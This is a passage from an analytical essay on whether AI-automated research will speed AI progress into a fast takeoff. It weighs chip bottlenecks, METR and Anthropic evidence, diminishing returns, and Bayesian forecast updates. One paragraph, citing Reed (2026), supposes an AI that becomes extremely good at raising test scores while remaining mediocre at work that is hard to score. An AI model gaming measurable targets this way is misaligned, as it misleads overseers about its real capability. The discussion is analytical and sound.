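Some algorithms also help only in very large models, so AI could discover a better one and still have to wait for enough chips to use it. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found that kind of algorithm because they expected to have more chips every year, and that they might find other kinds if they looked.

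The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so the supply of chips isn't fixed. Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments needed. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is the best direct evidence against the argument that progress will stall, though it comes from one company whose supply of chips is growing quickly.

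Another worry is that AI finds the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can't reach the high branches. Each better robot brings a burst of apples, and then the picking slows down. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program uses chips at 50% of their capacity, research can at most double that figure. AI could therefore cause a real acceleration that ends after a year.

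The gains may also be narrow. Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for companies to train on. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research need not lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. An AI could become extremely good at raising test scores while remaining mediocre at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but a narrow system might still discover a better learning method that also works in other areas.

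In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argued in late September that the data showed no sign of the predicted explosion, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October figures and METR's later assessment both make it harder to argue that nothing is speeding up. But Naam's broader doubt is still reasonable, since a doubled rate of progress is far from an explosion.

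### The results that should move a forecast most

METR's finding should change takeoff forecasts moderately. Forecasters had not thought such an acceleration very likely. In an August 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Anthropic's pace may have doubled by late 2026, although on a different measure.

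Suppose a forecaster thinks METR's result was 60% likely if a fast takeoff is coming and 40% likely if a slow one is. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from the last section's 42% to 52%. A larger ratio would be hard to defend while most of the evidence is secret, and because AI could also have doubled the pace if it were only a very good research tool.

It would be far more informative if AI progress reached four times its old pace while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, especially if outside investigators found this at two companies and on messy work as well as tests. She might give that a 60% chance of happening within two years if a fast takeoff is coming and 10% if it isn't, so seeing it would raise her probability of a fast takeoff from 52% to 87%. Cunningham and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a company gives randomly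 chosen teams more research labour, human or AI, but no more chips. If those teams' progress increased almost in proportion to the extra labour, the main argument for a stall would be much weaker.

The strongest evidence against a fast takeoff would be AI doing nearly all of a company's research for a year while the pace stayed at about twice the old rate. If she gave that a 10% chance under a fast takeoff and 50% under a slow one, seeing it would lower her probability of a fast takeoff from 52% to 18%. A return to the old pace after the current burst would also be strong evidence against a fast takeoff, unless the company had deliberately slowed down or run short of chips. A rise from 80% to 99% in the share of code that AI writes should hardly change her estimate, because she would expect it either way.
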